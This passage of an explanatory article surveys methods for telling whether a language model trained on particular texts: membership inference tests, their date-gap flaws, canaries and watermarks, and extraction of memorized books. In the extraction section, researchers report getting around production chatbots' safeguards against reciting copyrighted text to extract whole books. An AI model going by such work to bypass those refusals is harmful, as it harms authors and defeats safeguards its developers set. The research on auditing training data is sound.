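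Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, went further by building classifiers that never query a model. The crudest one extracts the dates mentioned in a text and labels it a member if they are all earlier than 2023. Others learn which words are typical of each group. These "blind" baselines beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks they tried, including these five:

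| Members and non-members | Measure | Best published test | Baseline that never queries the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after 2022 (WikiMIA) | Members caught at a 5% false-positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Famous books and books from 2023 or later (BookMIA) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |
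| Research papers from before March 2023 and from March 2023 | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers from February and March 2023 | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The word-based baselines had an advantage over scores such as Min-K%, because they learned from labeled examples of both groups. But the date rule, which needs no labeled examples, still caught 52.3% of WikiMIA's members, more than the best published test. The published tests may have detected something about training, but a high score on these benchmarks doesn't show whether a test detects training or dates.

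The two rows on research papers show how hard the problem is to fix. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* took its non-members from March 2023, the month after its corpus ended, to keep the date gap small, but its members included papers from many earlier years. Das and colleagues labeled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, which caught 10.6% of members with no false positives. In 2024 the original team tried again, with members from February 2023 only. Their best test then caught 2.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, close to the 1% that random scores would catch. Even with a gap of one month, papers from March were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI had released that month, or a marker from a conference whose deadline had just passed.

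### The strongest test under controlled conditions

The weak results on matched texts could mean that the tests were crude, or that a large model retains little trace of most individual texts. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by running LiRA at a scale nobody had attempted. They trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on samples of the C4 web corpus. Because they randomly chose half the texts for each model's training set, members and non-members didn't differ in date or style.

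With 128 reference models per target, LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC was only 0.547 to 0.699 when the target models were trained on each text once, with a typical amount of data for their size. The AUC did not rise steadily with model size, and doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved it by only 0.2%. Repetition had a much larger effect. Training a small model twice on each of half as many texts raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744, and the AUC reached 0.797 for a somewhat larger model after ten passes through its data.

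In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts with the highest scores and found that 713 were members. Picking at random would have found about 500, because half of all the candidates were members. If only a tenth of the candidates had been members, as in the auditor's example, only about 22% of the texts with scores like these would have been members.

Tests could also classify the same text as a member or a non-member of the training data, depending on the random order in which the model processed that data. Longer texts and those processed late in training were easier to detect.

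The 713 texts also show that a text can be in the training data without being memorized. Even the text that the model was most likely to reproduce would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. LiRA detected a slight improvement in the model's prediction of that text, far too small for the model to reproduce it reliably.

Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how well tests that use less computation can perform. That is reasonable for models like theirs, but commercial chatbots are far larger, and their developers may have trained on popular texts many times. A famous novel or a much-copied Wikipedia article could therefore be easier to detect than a typical page in C4. A blog post that appeared once is more like the texts in this experiment.

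### Testing with text alone

An investigator who can only send prompts has to estimate a model's predictions from what it writes. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, do this in three steps:

1. Give the model the first half of the text and ask it to continue, usually 50 times.
2. Measure how much of the true second half each continuation covers.
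3. Use the highest coverage as the score.

Coverage is the share of words in the true second half that belong to a run of at least L words matching the continuation. In the invented sentence about the widow Tarrant, the prompt would be "the widow Tarrant steeped willow bark" and the true ending "in cider and sold it weekly". If L is three, the continuation "in cider and gave it away" covers three of the six words and scores 0.5, while "in hot water for her neighbors" scores zero. Using the highest score among the continuations makes sense because even one close match is unlikely to be chance.

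Hallinan and colleagues' own results show how much the date gap matters. On an updated WikiMIA, with non-members from after March 2024, the test reached an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. They then built a harder benchmark from two versions of the same Wikipedia articles, one from the end of 2016 and one edited in 2024 or later. On that benchmark, the AUC fell to 0.57 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-4o. On random members and non-members from the Pile, the AUC was 0.53 or 0.54 for the four Pythia models tested.

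The harder benchmark may understate how well the test works. A new version of an article can keep wording from the old one, and a model may have trained on a version between the two. The Pile results don't have this problem but are still close to chance. Testing with the loss, which requires full token probabilities, did only slightly better on the Pile, at 0.54 to 0.56, so the lack of access to probabilities explains little of the poor performance.

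#### Sampling one word at a time

A long continuation soon diverges from the original text, and after that it carries little information about the remaining words. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) presents SimMIA, a test that avoids this problem by sampling only the next word. It gives the model the true text up to some point, collects several guesses at the next word, then moves forward one word and repeats.

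Suppose that after "the widow Tarrant steeped willow bark in" the model guesses "water" six times, "cider" three times and "vinegar" once. The simplest word score is the share of exact matches, here 0.3. SimMIA's standard version also gives partial credit for words with similar meanings. It then repeats the whole process with several known non-members, P, placed in front of the text, and averages the ratios:

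SimMIA(x) = −(1/n) × Σ [word score with P in front / word score without P]

Unrelated text should disrupt predictions more when the model was trained on the original, which would lower the ratio for training texts and so raise their score.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, use similar samples to estimate each word's probability. Their test, WPMIA, takes logarithms and averages them into an estimated log-likelihood (LL) for the whole text. It does this three times, with non-members in front, with likely members in front and with nothing in front:

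S(x) = (LL after non-members − LL after members) / LL alone

All three LL values are negative, so the score rises when the non-members lower the text's probability more than the members do. Testing 240 short Wikipedia excerpts this way, including those set aside as examples, took about 240,000 requests per model. This cost $267 for GPT-5-Chat, $241 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is at most a little over a dollar per excerpt.

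#### Quizzes

A quiz test checks whether the model recognizes a text. DE-COP (2024) shows the model a real passage from a book alongside three paraphrases that another language model wrote, and asks which is the original. It asks 24 times, once for each possible order of the four options, so that a bias toward the first answer doesn't affect the result. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 25%. The model might also recognize human writing by its style, so a score above 25% is weak evidence that the book was in the training data until the investigator compares it with scores for passages the model can't have seen. Researchers have since used DE-COP on O'Reilly Media's technical books.

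Hallinan and colleagues ran DE-COP using GPT-4o to write the paraphrases. On books from the BookMIA benchmark, its AUC was 0.84 or 0.85 for two versions of GPT-3.5 and 0.68 for a third. Das and colleagues' baseline had reached 0.914 on BookMIA without querying a model. On the Wikipedia benchmarks, DE-COP was close to chance for every model. Hallinan and colleagues suspect that weaker models answer multiple-choice questions too unreliably, but this can't fully explain the results for GPT-4, which reached only 0.56 on the updated WikiMIA.

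*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on a text's facts instead of its wording. GPT-4 writes four multiple-choice questions about each text, and if the target model answers at least two correctly, the text is labeled a member of the training data. The average AUC was 0.873 across six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. However, Chen and colleagues had first fine-tuned the models on the member texts. A fine-tuning set is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, and the model is trained on it last, so this result is weak evidence that the test could detect one article among trillions of pretraining tokens.

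The threshold is also lenient. With four options per question, a model that guessed at random would get at least two right for 26% of the texts. A model can learn a fact from another page, so a correct answer is weaker evidence than matching wording that a specific document was in the training data.

### Whether the 2026 tests avoid the date problem

SimMIA and WPMIA have the most impressive results on recent commercial models. Both sets of results come from WikiMIA-25, a benchmark that Yi and Li built with members from 2015 and 2016 and non-members from March to September 2025. The tests used 120 excerpts from each group, each 32 words long.

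| Test | Model | AUC | Members caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIA, as Yi and Li report it | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.867 | 51.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 29.2% |
| | GPT-5-Chat | 0.757 | 21.2% |
| SimMIA, as Niu and colleagues reran it | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.605 | 6.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.741 | 28.5% |
| | GPT-5-Chat | 0.833 | 37.2% |
| WPMIA | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.663 | 22.1% |
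| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% |
| | GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% |

WikiMIA-25 has a gap of more than eight years between the groups, wider than in the original WikiMIA, where a baseline without a model caught 94.7% of members. The two papers compare their methods only with tests that query a model, so the results don't show how well dates alone would separate the groups. A 32-word excerpt contains fewer clues for a baseline without a model, but an article's opening words often include a year.

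The example texts that both tests put before the excerpt could make this worse. On WikiMIA, which has the same kind of date gap, WPMIA's AUC for the model Pythia-6.9B was between 0.55 and 0.62 without examples and about 0.85 with them. The non-member examples there are recent Wikipedia articles, and having seven of them in the prompt may help a model predict another recent article, whether or not it trained on any of them. The test could then be measuring how closely a text resembles each set of examples.

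Other results fit this explanation. The AUC fell to 0.57 when Niu and colleagues used correctly labeled code from GitHub as the examples, and to 0.49 when they swapped three of the seven examples in each set. Yi and Li found that SimMIA worked better when the non-member examples resembled the text under test. Niu and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the examples need correct labels and a matching subject, which is also plausible. Telling the two explanations apart requires a benchmark without a date gap.

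Both papers use MIMIR, a benchmark from *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that draws members and non-members from the Pile. SimMIA's average AUC there was about 0.70, but this may be weaker evidence than it seems that SimMIA detects more than dates. Yi and Li chose a version that keeps only non-members sharing few seven-grams with the training data. This filter removes near copies of training texts, but it also leaves non-members that are less typical of the Pile. The plain loss score has an average AUC of 0.74 on that version for Pythia-6.9B, compared with 0.55 on Hallinan and colleagues' random sample from the Pile for a model of the same size. Most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers selected the non-members.

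The two sets of SimMIA results for Claude are another reason for caution. One paper reports an AUC of 0.867 and the other 0.605, and the small sample can't explain a gap that large. The rerun wasn't simply a worse version of the test, because it produced a higher figure for GPT-5-Chat than the original did. It is hard to use the test as evidence against a developer when the result depends this much on who runs it.

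Even if the scores are accurate, many of the alarms would be false. If 100 of an auditor's 1,000 articles were again in the training data, WPMIA's rates for GPT-5-Chat would give 67 correct alarms and 45 false ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they would give 22 correct alarms and 45 false ones.

Newer benchmarks try to remove the differences between members and non-members before testing. *CheckMIABench* (2026) provides cleaner sets for two families of open models and checks them with baselines that don't use a model. It concludes that earlier tests were accurate mainly because the two groups of texts differed. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches members and non-members in three respects and uses infini-gram to check that the non-members are absent from the training data of the OLMo 2 models. The best of 18 tests reached an AUC of 0.68, about the same as LiRA's in Hayes and colleagues' experiments. Carefully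 selected mathematical text was much easier to detect than other kinds, and detection became easier with model size only up to 13 billion weights.

The same benchmark has a second version with deliberately mismatched texts, on which the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate on encyclopedia articles could therefore have a much higher rate on news reports or novels. Some researchers argue that such tests can't prove that a text was in the training data, because nobody can collect the right non-members to measure the false-positive rate.

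## Tests whose false-positive rate is known

A membership test can support an accusation only if someone can say how often it accuses wrongly. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no outsider can say this about a commercial model, however good the test becomes. The rate they have in mind concerns a model that nobody has trained:

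false-positive rate = the probability that S(x) > κ when the developer trains on everything except x

To measure a test's false-positive rate, an investigator would have to train the model many times without the text and count how often the text's score still passed the threshold. Outsiders don't have the rest of the training data or the training procedure, and training a large model even once costs far too much.

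Published tests instead measure how often other texts from outside the training data pass the threshold on the one model that exists, which is easier. Zhang and colleagues show how far the two rates can differ with an extreme example. Suppose that, because of randomness in training, half of all models that never saw a certain text would still predict it very well, and that this never happens with any other unseen text. Checking the other texts would give a false-positive rate of zero, but the true rate for this text is 50%. Hayes and colleagues saw a milder version when their verdict on a text changed with the random order of the training data.

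### Replies that don't supply the missing comparison

Comparing texts from just before the model's cutoff date with texts from just after it removes most of the difference in dates, but it tests only texts published in the last few weeks before the cutoff. If the developer copied the site a year earlier, none of those texts were in the training data. New pages are also among the hardest to detect because they have had little time to spread to other sites.

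Another reply is to compare the printed version of an article with its unpublished drafts. If a model predicts the printed version much better, it presumably trained on that version. Zhang and colleagues answer with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the book's publication led people to write many web articles about him. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the novels.

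This objection is strongest for famous works. Few other pages will repeat an obscure blog post, so its drafts make a better comparison. But the final version is usually more polished than the drafts, and a model may score it higher for that reason alone.

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a procedure that runs on top of existing tests and limits the expected share of false alarms among the texts they flag. But any such guarantee needs an estimate of how texts outside the training data would score, and Zhang and colleagues dispute that estimate. The accuser may also be dishonest. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how a disgruntled author could plant other text online that makes a test flag a work the developer never used.

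The argument shows that nobody can put a number on the error rate for an arbitrary published text, but high scores can still be useful. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, found that training on a document left a measurable trace. Short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were easier to identify individually when similar posts from outside the training data were available. For other texts, the error rate was too high to accuse anyone over a single document. An investigator can therefore use a high score to decide where to look next, a use Zhang and colleagues accept.

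### Drawing one string at random

The method that works is to create the comparison before publishing. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random nine-digit numbers, picks one at random to print in its articles, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later, an investigator obtains the model's loss on each of the 1,000 numbers and ranks the numbers from lowest loss to highest.

If the model never trained on the published number, that number is equally likely to land at any rank. The chance that it lands in the top ten is 10 in 1,000, so if it ranks 10th, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong without training) is 0.01. In general, for a string that ranks *k*th or better among *N*:

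false-positive rate ≤ k / N

This holds for any model and any training procedure, because the newspaper drew its number at random. A model may assign an unusually high probability to one of the numbers, but the newspaper is unlikely to have drawn that one. With 1,000 numbers the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so a newspaper that wants stronger evidence needs to draw from more.

The bound holds only if the draw is truly random and the choice doesn't affect anything else in the training data. A meaningless number that only web crawlers read meets the second condition far better than a hero's name does. A low p-value shows only that the model trained on the number, which could have come from a pirate site that copied the article. Repeated testing also weakens the evidence. If the newspaper tests 20 models that weren't trained on its number, it has an 18% chance of at least one false positive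 at the 0.01 level.

### Canaries and copyright traps

Security researchers call a planted string of this kind a canary. Mapmakers long used a similar trick, adding a fake street to catch copiers. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested canaries on a 1.3-billion-weight model that a partner team was training from scratch on three trillion tokens. They used another language model to generate the traps, then inserted one trap per book into public-domain books, repeating it at random places up to 1,000 times.

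In books without traps, existing tests did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52. The table shows the AUC of the best test on the traps.

| Length of trap | Repeated 10 times | Repeated 100 times | Repeated 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Even the best result, an AUC of 0.748, means a trap would rank only about 250th among 1,000 alternatives on average. One book with one such trap would seldom produce a p-value of 0.01, so a publisher would have to combine results from many books. The AUC was higher for traps with stranger wording, rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable traps to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

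Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, found that far fewer repetitions can be enough in a larger model. They studied BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, whose training data already contained many hashes. A hash is a random-looking string of letters and digits that a program computes from a file. They compared the model's loss on each hash with its loss on random strings of the same form. Detection was reliable for hashes that occurred at least 90 times. Some 128-character hashes stood out after 12 occurrences, while 32-character ones needed more than 100.

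BLOOM has about 135 times as many weights as the model with the traps and trained on about an eighth as much text, which probably explains much of the difference. Two long hashes that occurred many times within one document left only a weak trace, so a publisher would do better to spread a string over many pages. In small models that Wei and colleagues trained, marking more than about 200 documents had little further effect.

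These methods rely on repeating a string, so deduplication can undermine them. Removing duplicate pages leaves the copies in place, because the pages they appear on differ. Removing repeated passages would delete most copies, but this takes a great deal of computing on a large corpus. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes getting around passage-level deduplication by planting slightly different versions of the string instead of exact copies.

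Quality filters are less of a problem. Meeus and colleagues found that the rule-based and predictability filters developers commonly use didn't affect their traps. The crawler software that Common Crawl uses also picked up a trap they had hidden in an invisible part of a web page. A developer who looks for hidden or random-looking text could still remove it. Wei and colleagues also tested an invisible mark that swaps letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. A developer can erase this mark by converting the letters back, and it makes a page harder for search engines to index.

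### Random rewording

A publisher can also hide the random choice in ordinary prose. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite each document several times. Each version has its own secret key, which sorts the vocabulary into favored and disfavored words based on the preceding words, and the software nudges the model toward the favored ones. The publisher releases one version and keeps the others private. A model trained on the released version should predict it slightly better than the private ones, and averaging over hundreds of documents makes this small difference detectable.

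Rastogi and colleagues tested this by further training a Pythia model with one billion weights on 6.7 billion tokens, including reworded questions from four AI benchmarks. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the total. The p-values ranged from 0.000007 to 0.0007, while ordinary membership tests on the same questions did no better than chance. About 600 questions were enough. The method also detected 44 posts from a newsletter, with a p-value of 0.002. Deduplication would not remove the passages, because each appears only once. The drawback is that a machine rewrites the text. When authors reviewed 40 rewritten abstracts of their own papers, they wanted changes to 12.

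The test's actual false-positive rate can exceed its nominal rate. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, ran the test with 1,000 random sets of keys on models that had never seen the reworded text. At a nominal rate of 5%, it gave false alarms in up to 15.8% of cases, even without a step in the original recipe that made the error worse. A model may happen to be biased toward the wording that one key produces, and if the publisher uses that key throughout, the bias affects every document in the same direction. The standard formula for the p-value assumes that no such bias exists. Choosing keys at random gives a known error rate only when the p-value is calculated from that random draw. Rastogi and colleagues' design allows different keys for each document, which should largely solve the problem.

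*Perturb Your Data* (2025) presents a related method that produced no false positives in the paper's own test. Like STAMP, the method needs the model's probabilities for text the investigator supplies.

#### Marks that show up in a chatbot's replies

Huang and colleagues' own method needs only text. They draw 250 secret pairs of fairly common words at random and have GPT-5 make small edits so that the words in each pair occur together more often. In one science question, the edits added "people" and "planet" and removed "activity" and "animals". The investigator then collects thousands of replies from the suspect model and counts how many secret pairs occur together unusually often compared with other pairs. If 5% of all possible pairs pass that test, about 12 or 13 of the 250 secret pairs should pass by chance. A count of 25 or more would occur by chance in about one draw in a thousand.

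In tests on four models with 2 to 9 billion weights, the method found the mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% level, using 20,000 replies per run. On one of the models, 5,000 replies were enough. An earlier text-only method, from *Leave No TRACE* (2025), succeeded in 36 of the 60. The mark mostly survived random deletions and synonym swaps in 20% or 30% of the text, but a developer could erase it by having a language model rewrite all the text before training.

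These results come from models fine-tuned on 1,000 marked questions, each seen three times. When Huang and colleagues mixed in other text until the marked questions were 0.7% of the total, only the two larger models still showed the mark. A newspaper archive of a billion tokens would be 0.01% of a ten-trillion-token pretraining corpus, so the method may well fail there. *SLIM* (2026) presents a text-only mark for people who own a tiny share of the corpus. It pairs similar openings with very different continuations, so that a model trained on them becomes unstable when it continues such an opening. Huang and colleagues object that this distorts the meaning of the text.

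### Pooling weak signals from a whole collection

Most owners have never planted anything in their texts, and dataset inference is meant for them. It tests a whole collection at once by combining several membership scores for each text and comparing the results with those for a held-out set of similar texts that the model can't have seen. Suppose training raises a text's score by a tenth of the normal spread between texts, which is too small a change to detect in one text. With 1,000 texts in each group, the averages would differ by about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would put the average for the owner's texts at least that much higher about once in 80 tries.

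Pooling magnifies any other difference between the groups just as much. If the held-out texts are a little newer or less polished, a large enough sample will make the collection look like training data when it isn't. The held-out texts must therefore come from the same source and period as the collection but never have been online, and few owners have such a set. Even with a suitable set, the method can fail to detect training data. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, it detected two of the four benchmarks when the held-out texts were unseen questions from the same benchmarks, and none when they were private rewordings.

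Synthetic text is one way to fill the gap. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, describe an approach that trains a generator on the suspect collection, uses it to write new endings for the texts, and corrects for remaining differences between real and generated text. They object that this takes a lot of computing and still leaves some difference. The leftover difference is a concern because Rastogi and colleagues found that a simple word-counting program could usually tell human-written text from machine rewordings. Synthetic text also can't reproduce the effects of publication, so the Harry Potter problem remains.

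### Identifiers that are already random

Rossi and colleagues' solution is to use random strings that a collection already contains, such as hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses, so no one has to plan ahead. Because a program made each string by a known rule, an investigator can run the rule again to produce as many alternatives as needed.

They took 100 such identifiers from each collection and generated 127 alternatives for each one. They scored all of them with several membership tests, trained a program to combine the scores, and checked whether the real identifiers ranked higher than expected by chance. For three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion weights and for OLMo-7B, the p-value was 0.0031 or less for every collection in the training data and at least 0.06 for every collection outside it. Wei and colleagues needed 90 repetitions to detect a single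 hash, but pooling 100 different identifiers reduces the need for repetition.

Filtering seems to be a minor obstacle, since the Dolma corpus still contains tens of thousands of identifiers despite heavy cleaning. Mistakes in generating the alternatives matter more. For example, the test gives false positives if the real hashes are in lower case and the alternatives are in capitals.

A more serious weakness is that people copy natural identifiers, which, unlike canaries, mean something to them. Wei and colleagues mention the hash of an empty file, which appears in error messages across the web. A low p-value shows that the model trained on these strings, but not which source they came from, so an investigator who wants to name a particular collection should first discard every identifier that also appears elsewhere. The method suits code and technical forums better than news or fiction, and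 it too requires token probabilities.

### What a newspaper or an author can do now

A newspaper can prepare to test models trained on its future articles. It could generate several thousand long random strings, draw one, and deposit the full list and a record of the draw with a notary. It would then hide the chosen string in a few hundred articles. Using a new string each year would help date the copying. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* repeated OLMo 2's post-training and found that 89% of the effect of pretraining on a document remained, so later training probably won't erase the trace. The same study found that works became testable once they appeared four to eight times, so articles that other sites reprint are the best candidates.

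The newspaper can run this test itself on open-weight models. For ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, it would need the developer's cooperation or a court order, because outsiders can't get those models' probabilities for text of their choice. The newspaper could also use word-pair edits, which can be tested using only the chatbot's replies, but nobody has shown that these work in pretraining.

A novelist can't print a trap 1,000 times, but she could draw dozens of trivial details at random, such as phone numbers and license plates, and keep the unused alternatives. She could then rank each printed detail against its alternatives and pool the ranks. Reviewers are unlikely to repeat a license plate, which avoids the Harry Potter problem. Nobody seems to have tested this on a real novel, and details that appear only once may leave too weak a trace.

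If text is already online, its owner can no longer make the draw. She can write 999 alternatives to a published sentence today, but she can't show that she was equally likely to publish any of them. Unless the text happens to contain natural identifiers, the only remaining method Zhang and colleagues accept is to get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word.

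## Getting a model to reproduce its training text

A model that writes out a long, distinctive passage word for word almost certainly trained on that passage or something very close to it. Deliberately getting a model to do this is called extraction. It works on text that is already online, needs no planted strings, and can succeed with only prompts and replies. Its main weakness is that investigators will find nothing for most texts, because models memorize only a small part of what they train on.

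### Length, rarity and predictability

A longer match is stronger evidence because the output could diverge from the source at every extra token. If each token has a 0.9 probability of matching, the probability of an exact match is about one in 200 for 50 tokens and about one in 38,000 for 100.

A model is far less likely to reproduce text it has never seen. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested this with a novel published after Meta had finished training its Llama 3.1 models. They cut the novel into about 62,000 overlapping passages and calculated how likely the model was to continue each one correctly for 50 tokens. Excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the highest probability was around one in 10 quadrillion. They count a passage as memorized only if the probability is at least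 one in 1,000, which is about 10 trillion times higher.

Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies, because this check relies on other unseen texts. But the margin is so wide that an unseen text would have to be extremely unusual to pass by chance.

A model can reproduce parts of a book it didn't train on if the book quotes well-known text. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 could continue the text in four short passages, all of them famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. An investigator who tried only those lines would have wrongly concluded that Phi 4 had trained on the book.

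Predictable text also makes sources hard to identify. In an experiment described in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers gave a small OLMo 2 model the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data. For many documents, especially software licenses and other boilerplate, the model reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly. The easiest text to extract is therefore often the least useful for identifying a source. Short passages have the same problem, which affects tests that ask chatbots to complete phrases from state media.

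### Verbatim, near-verbatim and probabilistic extraction

The traditional test, called verbatim extraction, takes 100 tokens of known training text and gives the model the first 50. The model generates its most probable token at each step, and the test succeeds if the 50 tokens it generates exactly match the rest of the text. Near-verbatim extraction also accepts outputs with a few differences, for example up to five tokens added, removed or replaced. Probabilistic extraction measures how often the model produces the passage when the software picks tokens with some randomness.

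In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) show how much the result depends on the definition of extraction. They gave a Llama 1 model with 13 billion weights an excerpt from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3%. But when the model always took the most likely token, its output differed slightly from the book and would have failed the traditional test. That output had a probability of 14.8%, and another near match had 6.7%. Together, the three give a near-verbatim probability of at least about 36%.

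If a passage comes out with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a *p* = 1% chance of producing the passage, the chance of missing it in all 100 tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of seeing it at least once is about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 300 tries. If *p* is 0.1%, 100 tries will reveal the passage less than 10% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 tries. This calculation assumes each try is a fresh random draw. Repetition helps much less if a filter blocks the passage whenever it appears.

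With open weights, the verbatim probability can be calculated without sampling, by running the model once over the passage and multiplying the probabilities it gives each token. Near-verbatim probability is much harder to calculate because there are so many variants to count. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has over a trillion versions that differ in at most two places. The 2026 method keeps only the most probable partial continuations at each step, usually 20, and adds up the probabilities of those that end close enough to the original. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the near-verbatim probability, and finding it takes about as much computation as sampling 20 outputs. Estimating a probability of 0.1% reliably by sampling would take about 100,000 outputs.

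For the largest OLMo 2 model, counting near-verbatim matches raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages that had zero probability of being reproduced verbatim had a probability above 85% of being reproduced near-verbatim. An investigator who accepts only perfect copies can miss text that the model reproduces with small changes most of the time.

### From short strings to whole books

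In 2021, Carlini and colleagues first showed that a language model could output parts of its training data word for word. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT, and their longest exact match was slightly over 4,000 characters. Neither team had the model's training data, so both compared its outputs with outside text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2023 team counted an output only if at least 50 tokens, or roughly 38 words, exactly matched a stand-in corpus of text that developers had probably used. This test excluded text that ChatGPT had made up, but the team couldn't confirm that an output came from the training data if it was missing from the stand-in corpus.

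Ahmed and colleagues started from particular books instead. In August and September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on 13 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that has circulated since 2020. They gave each model the start of a book, usually a sentence or two, and let it write the rest. In some runs, they had to get around safeguards against reciting copyrighted text.

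The measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in long matching blocks, in the right order. A program first joins matching runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. Only the matching words count, so runs of 60, 50 and 30 words separated by single changed words would count as 140 words. An isolated run of 90 words would be discarded.

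The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of continuing the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each figure comes from a single run, with settings the researchers tuned for that model, so the figures don't rank the models by how much they memorized. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter because it refused to continue. The researchers extracted more of the book from the model in a more intensive attempt that supplied more of the book's own text.

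*Harry Potter* was also an unusually favorable case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of three other books (*1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*), but recall was 10% or less in most of the experiments. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that came to about 3,700 words, far too many to attribute to chance. GPT-4.1's recall for that book was zero, even though it wrote scenes with the right characters and similar events. It could have learned those from reviews or fan sites, so the resemblance is weak evidence that it trained on the novel itself.

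As a control, the researchers also tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models got past the opening. The percentages come from deliberate attempts to extract text, so they don't measure how often chatbots recite books in ordinary use. They also don't settle whether a memorized book is legally a copy.

### The same book in different models

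Open weights allow a much more thorough search. In the 200-book study, Cooper and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments on 14 open-weight models. They chose half of the books at random from Books3 and picked the other half to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that the model would reproduce the second half of the window when given the first. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall in at least one passage whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

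The training data for all three models in this table included Books3, which contains both books. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter*: coverage at 1% or more | *Harry Potter*: coverage at 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*: coverage at 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% |
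| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that it generated a nearly perfect copy of all 304 pages from only the book's first few words. But it could complete only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. An average across a corpus is therefore a poor guide to how much of any one author's book a model has memorized. Popular books tended to be memorized more fully, probably in part because so many other pages quote them.

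### Recall after fine-tuning

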